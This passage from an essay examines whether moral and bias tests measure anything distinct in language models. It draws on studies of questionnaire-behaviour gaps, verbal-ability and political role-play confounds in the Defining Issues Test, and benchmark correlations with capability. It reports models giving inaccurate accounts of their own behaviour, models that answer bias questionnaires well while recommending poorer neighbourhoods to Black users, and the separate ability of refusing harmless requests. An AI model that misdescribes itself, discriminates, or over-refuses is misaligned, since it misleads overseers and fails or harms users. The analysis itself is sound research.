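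The results on sexism and racism are harder to explain away, because the correlations were moderately to strongly negative. The researchers asked models to recommend neighbourhoods to users who differed only in race. The less racist a model's questionnaire answers were, the poorer the areas it tended to recommend to Black users relative to white users. Jung and colleagues suggest that blunt statements about race or women trigger the caution that developers train into models, while ordinary requests don't. The same could happen on a moral test whose items are obviously about morality.

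### What models say about themselves and what they do

In 2024, Nunes and colleagues gave GPT-4 and Claude 2.1 the same questionnaire along with 68 short descriptions of wrongdoing, such as a runner taking a shortcut in a marathon. They tested whether the values a model endorsed in general terms predicted how harshly it judged particular acts. They used 189 valid runs of GPT-4 and 158 of Claude.

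In people, the five questionnaire scores explained 17% to 38% of the variation in ratings, depending on the kind of wrongdoing, and each value predicted ratings of the matching acts. The scores explained at most 6% of the variation for GPT-4 and 10% for Claude, and Nunes and colleagues called the models moral hypocrites. Five unrelated scores would explain about 3% by chance.

That verdict goes beyond the evidence, because the variation was between runs of a single model. The runs of a model with perfectly firm values would differ only by noise, so it could get the same result as a hypocritical model. The study also compared two kinds of judgment, so it couldn't have shown whether the models act on their values.

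*An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* avoids the first problem by comparing different models. Its author, Juan Manuel Contreras, also answered the objection that human questionnaires ask about the wrong traits. He wrote 300 new items about chatbot behavior, such as refusing ambiguous requests or adding disclaimers, and gave each item to every model 30 times. The answers formed five reliable traits. He then collected 2,500 replies to ordinary requests. Three AI models rated all the replies on the five traits, and 151 people rated a sample of 300.

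| Trait | Self-description and people's ratings | AI ratings and people's ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Responsiveness | 0.18 | 0.59 |
| Deference | −0.10 | 0.25 |
| Guardedness | −0.14 | 0.63 |
| Boldness | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Verbosity | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Average | 0.09 | 0.51 |

People and AI raters saw many of the same differences between models (second column), so the models' behaviour differs in recognisable ways. The models' self-descriptions hardly reflected these differences. The average in the first column has a 95% interval of −0.07 to 0.18, so even a modest link across the five traits is unlikely. Claude Opus 4.6, for example, described itself as far less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded than average.

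These traits aren't moral abilities, and a model can judge other people's conduct well while describing itself badly. The study's clearest lesson for moral testing is that reliable scores can fail to predict conduct. The five scales had reliabilities of at least 0.93, better than many human questionnaires, but barely predicted behaviour.

Contreras's study also shows a risk in using AI models to rate conduct. Self-described responsiveness correlated at 0.53 with the AI ratings but only 0.18 with people's ratings. Contreras found the difference statistically significant (p = 0.04), without correcting for the number of comparisons. A researcher using only AI raters could therefore have concluded that the self-descriptions were accurate. A shared bias of this kind can't easily explain the failure in Jung's study, because it would have made the questionnaire look more predictive.

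Judgments may predict decisions better when both concern the same situation. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked models what would be right, what people would probably do and what they themselves would decide. The models predicted that people would favour loyalty in some relationships, but their own decisions followed their judgments of what was right, which consistently favoured fairness. This is some evidence that the models' judgments and choices are consistent. But the decisions were answers to a question about a described dilemma, so they don't show what a model would do if it faced the same conflict during another task.

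### Does the Defining Issues Test measure verbal ability?

The Defining Issues Test has faced a similar challenge in people. Its P-score depends on how highly someone ranks principled considerations, which take some reading skill to understand. People with more verbal ability tend to score higher, with correlations typically between 0.2 and 0.5.

Sanders, Lubinski and Benbow (1995), in *Does the Defining Issues Test Measure Psychological Phenomena Distinct from Verbal Ability?*, found that intellectually gifted adolescents scored well above others their age on the test, and concluded that superior verbal ability accounted for the difference. If they are right, the P-score is mostly an indirect measure of verbal ability, which a vocabulary test measures more simply.

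Thoma, Narvaez and colleagues replied in *Does Moral Judgment Development Reduce to Political Attitudes or Verbal Ability?* (1999) that a correlation with verbal ability doesn't settle whether the P-score measures something distinct. They argued that the important question is whether the P-score still predicts other things once researchers control for verbal ability, and they reviewed evidence that it does.

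Suppose P-scores have a correlation of 0.4 with verbal ability, and verbal ability has a correlation of 0.2 with conduct. If P-scores predicted conduct only because of verbal ability, we would expect their correlation with conduct to be 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08. A correlation of 0.3 would be too high for that explanation. This argument isn't conclusive, because vocabulary tests measure verbal ability imperfectly, so controlling for a vocabulary score leaves some verbal ability uncontrolled. Still, the reply seems right about what would count as evidence, and a moral test can be useful even if it overlaps with verbal ability.

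The overlap matters more for language models, since they are best at writing and understanding text. P-scores have a standard deviation of about 15 points in people. If the correlation with verbal ability is 0.4, someone whose verbal ability is two standard deviations above average should score about 12 points higher for that reason alone, which is most of the gap between ordinary adults and graduate students. If verbal ability helps models as it helps people, a model with only average moral maturity could therefore reach the graduate range.

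### Answering as a political radical

Emler, Renwick and Malone (1983) raised a different doubt in *The Relationship Between Moral Reasoning and Political Orientation*. Left-wing students in their study had higher P-scores than moderate and right-wing students. When students retook the test, answering as they thought a political radical would, the moderate and right-wing students raised their scores substantially.

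On Kohlberg's theory, people shouldn't be able to do this, because they can't use reasoning from a stage they haven't reached. Emler and colleagues concluded that the students already understood the principled arguments but didn't normally choose them, because they sounded left-wing. If they're right, the P-score measures political identity more than ability.

An earlier experiment gives the test some support. In McGeorge's (1975) *Susceptibility to Faking of the Defining Issues Test of Moral Development*, students could lower their scores on purpose but didn't raise them when they tried to give the most principled answers they could. This is consistent with students raising their scores by answering as a radical would, if they know which considerations a radical would like but not which ones count as the most principled. Even so, a score that people can raise by adopting a political character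 isn't a pure measure of how well they can reason.

Emler's result is a bigger problem for language models. The students played a part for an hour and then went back to their own opinions. A model's usual answers come partly from training it to play a particular kind of assistant, and companies could have trained the same system to play another. Researchers could ask a model to take the test as a radical, as a conservative and without any such instruction. If its P-score moved from 35 to 65 between the two characters, a score of 60 without instructions would mostly reflect the character its developers had chosen. This wouldn't show that the model lacked ability, because it must at least recognise the principled considerations to answer as a principled radical.

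### Do ethics tests for models follow general capability?

In *Safetywashing* (2024), Richard Ren and colleagues gave each model a single score for general capability and compared it with the model's scores on safety tests. According to *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (Desai, Truong and colleagues, 2026), the study's main result was that many safety tests ranked models in much the same order as general capability did. The title *Safetywashing* refers to the danger that companies will present ordinary gains in capability as progress in safety.

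Desai and colleagues tested the idea more broadly by running 53 models on 56 tests. They dropped four tests because most models scored about as well as the best, and four because scores depended too much on answer format. Tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour correlated more strongly with tests of capability, such as reasoning and knowledge, than with one another. The pattern held for models released before October 2024 and for later ones.

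They also used the Rasch model to predict which individual items each language model would get right. For each pair of tests, they made these predictions first with one ability for both tests and then with a separate ability for each. They scored the predictions by the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer had a higher predicted probability of being correct than a randomly chosen wrong answer. The table shows how much this chance rose when each test had its own ability.

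| Pair of tests | Average improvement |
|---|---|
| Two capability tests of the same kind | 0.012 |
| An ethics test and a capability test | 0.012 |
| Two safety tests of the same kind | 0.032 |
| Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones | 0.062 |

Treating ethics as a separate ability helped no more than separating two capability tests of the same kind did on average, although that average combines a gain of 0.016 for two reasoning tests with one of only 0.002 for two knowledge tests. On this evidence, the ethics tests measure little that capability tests don't. However, refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones clearly need separate abilities, which fits the negative correlations Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found between the two.

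The result for ethics is less general than it looks because it rests on just two tests, ETHICS, which uses crowd-labelled scenarios, and MoralChoice. The researchers dropped the clear-cut half of MoralChoice because models hardly differed on it. In the remaining dilemmas, neither action is clearly right, and the score is the average probability that a model chooses a given action. A higher score there doesn't mean better judgment, so there is no reason to expect it to agree closely with accuracy on ETHICS. The intervals in the table are very narrow, but they account only for the choice of items, not for the choice of models.

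Some of the link with capability may also come from how the tests are built. MMLU, one of the knowledge tests, includes scenarios from ETHICS. Desai and colleagues found that tests with the same answer format often correlated more strongly than tests on the same subject. In particular, whether an AI model graded the answers was a better predictor of how closely two tests correlated than their subjects were.

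BBQ is a test for social bias, but its scores can also reflect how carefully a model reads. In one item, Maria and John often go to the gym together, and the question is who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model might choose John because of sexist bias or because it read carelessly. Accuracy on BBQ correlated more strongly with reasoning tests than with other tests of bias. A careful reader can likewise answer many moral scenarios without making a moral judgment.

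MoReBench, which marks models' reasoning against experts' criteria, is more distinct from general ability than some other moral tests, because results in mathematics, coding and science poorly predict its scores. This doesn't show that it measures moral reasoning, since the length of a model's answer also affects its score.

### Why a general factor doesn't separate people from models

Even if models' moral scores mostly reflect general ability, that is not evidence that the tests measure something different in models than in people. People's scores on nearly all mental tests also correlate with one another, which psychologists describe with a general factor, and P-scores are related to this factor through verbal ability. But finding a general factor in both groups is not evidence that it is the same factor.

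The factor can also have different causes. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, analysed a large public collection of test results for language models. Ordinary factor models produced one dominant factor that seemed to stand in for model size, the number of adjustable values inside a model. When Kearns added size to the statistical model, the dominant factor disappeared and the fit improved. Language models can differ in size a thousandfold, and people have no counterpart to this. The single component that dominated 50 models' questionnaire answers seemed partly to track how readily the models described an inner life.

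The sizes of the correlations in models and humans aren't comparable, because models vary much more than people do. The models in the study by Desai and colleagues ranged from 0.5 billion to 685 billion parameters, among those whose developers had published the figure. A human sample that varied as much might run from young children to professors, and almost any two tests would correlate strongly in it.

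We can calculate how much this matters. If a sample's general ability is u times as spread out, and nothing else about the relationship changes, a correlation of r becomes

r′ = ur / √(1 + r²(u² − 1))

Suppose a moral test has a correlation of 0.3 with general ability in people. In a group whose ability is four times as spread out, the correlation would be 0.78. The test would then seem to measure little except general ability, even though a given gain in ability would raise the moral score by the same amount in both groups.

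Controlling for general ability helps, but it can remove part of what the test should measure, because judging a moral case well takes reasoning. To judge whether a medical trial exploits its participants, for example, someone has to work out who bears the risks and what the participants understood when they agreed. If little of the score remains after this control, the test may measure nothing moral, or good moral judgment in these cases may be mostly good reasoning about the right facts.

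Conduct is a better way to tell these apart. Researchers could choose models with nearly equal general ability but different moral scores, give each one many ordinary tasks that contain a moral problem nobody points out, and have people rate what it does. They could then compare the correlation between moral scores and conduct ratings in these models with the same correlation in a group of people who are similarly close in ability. If the scores predicted conduct about as well in both groups, that would be evidence that they mean something similar in both. If they predicted conduct only in people, a model's high score would be a poor reason to trust it with decisions, however closely that score agreed with its results on other moral tests.
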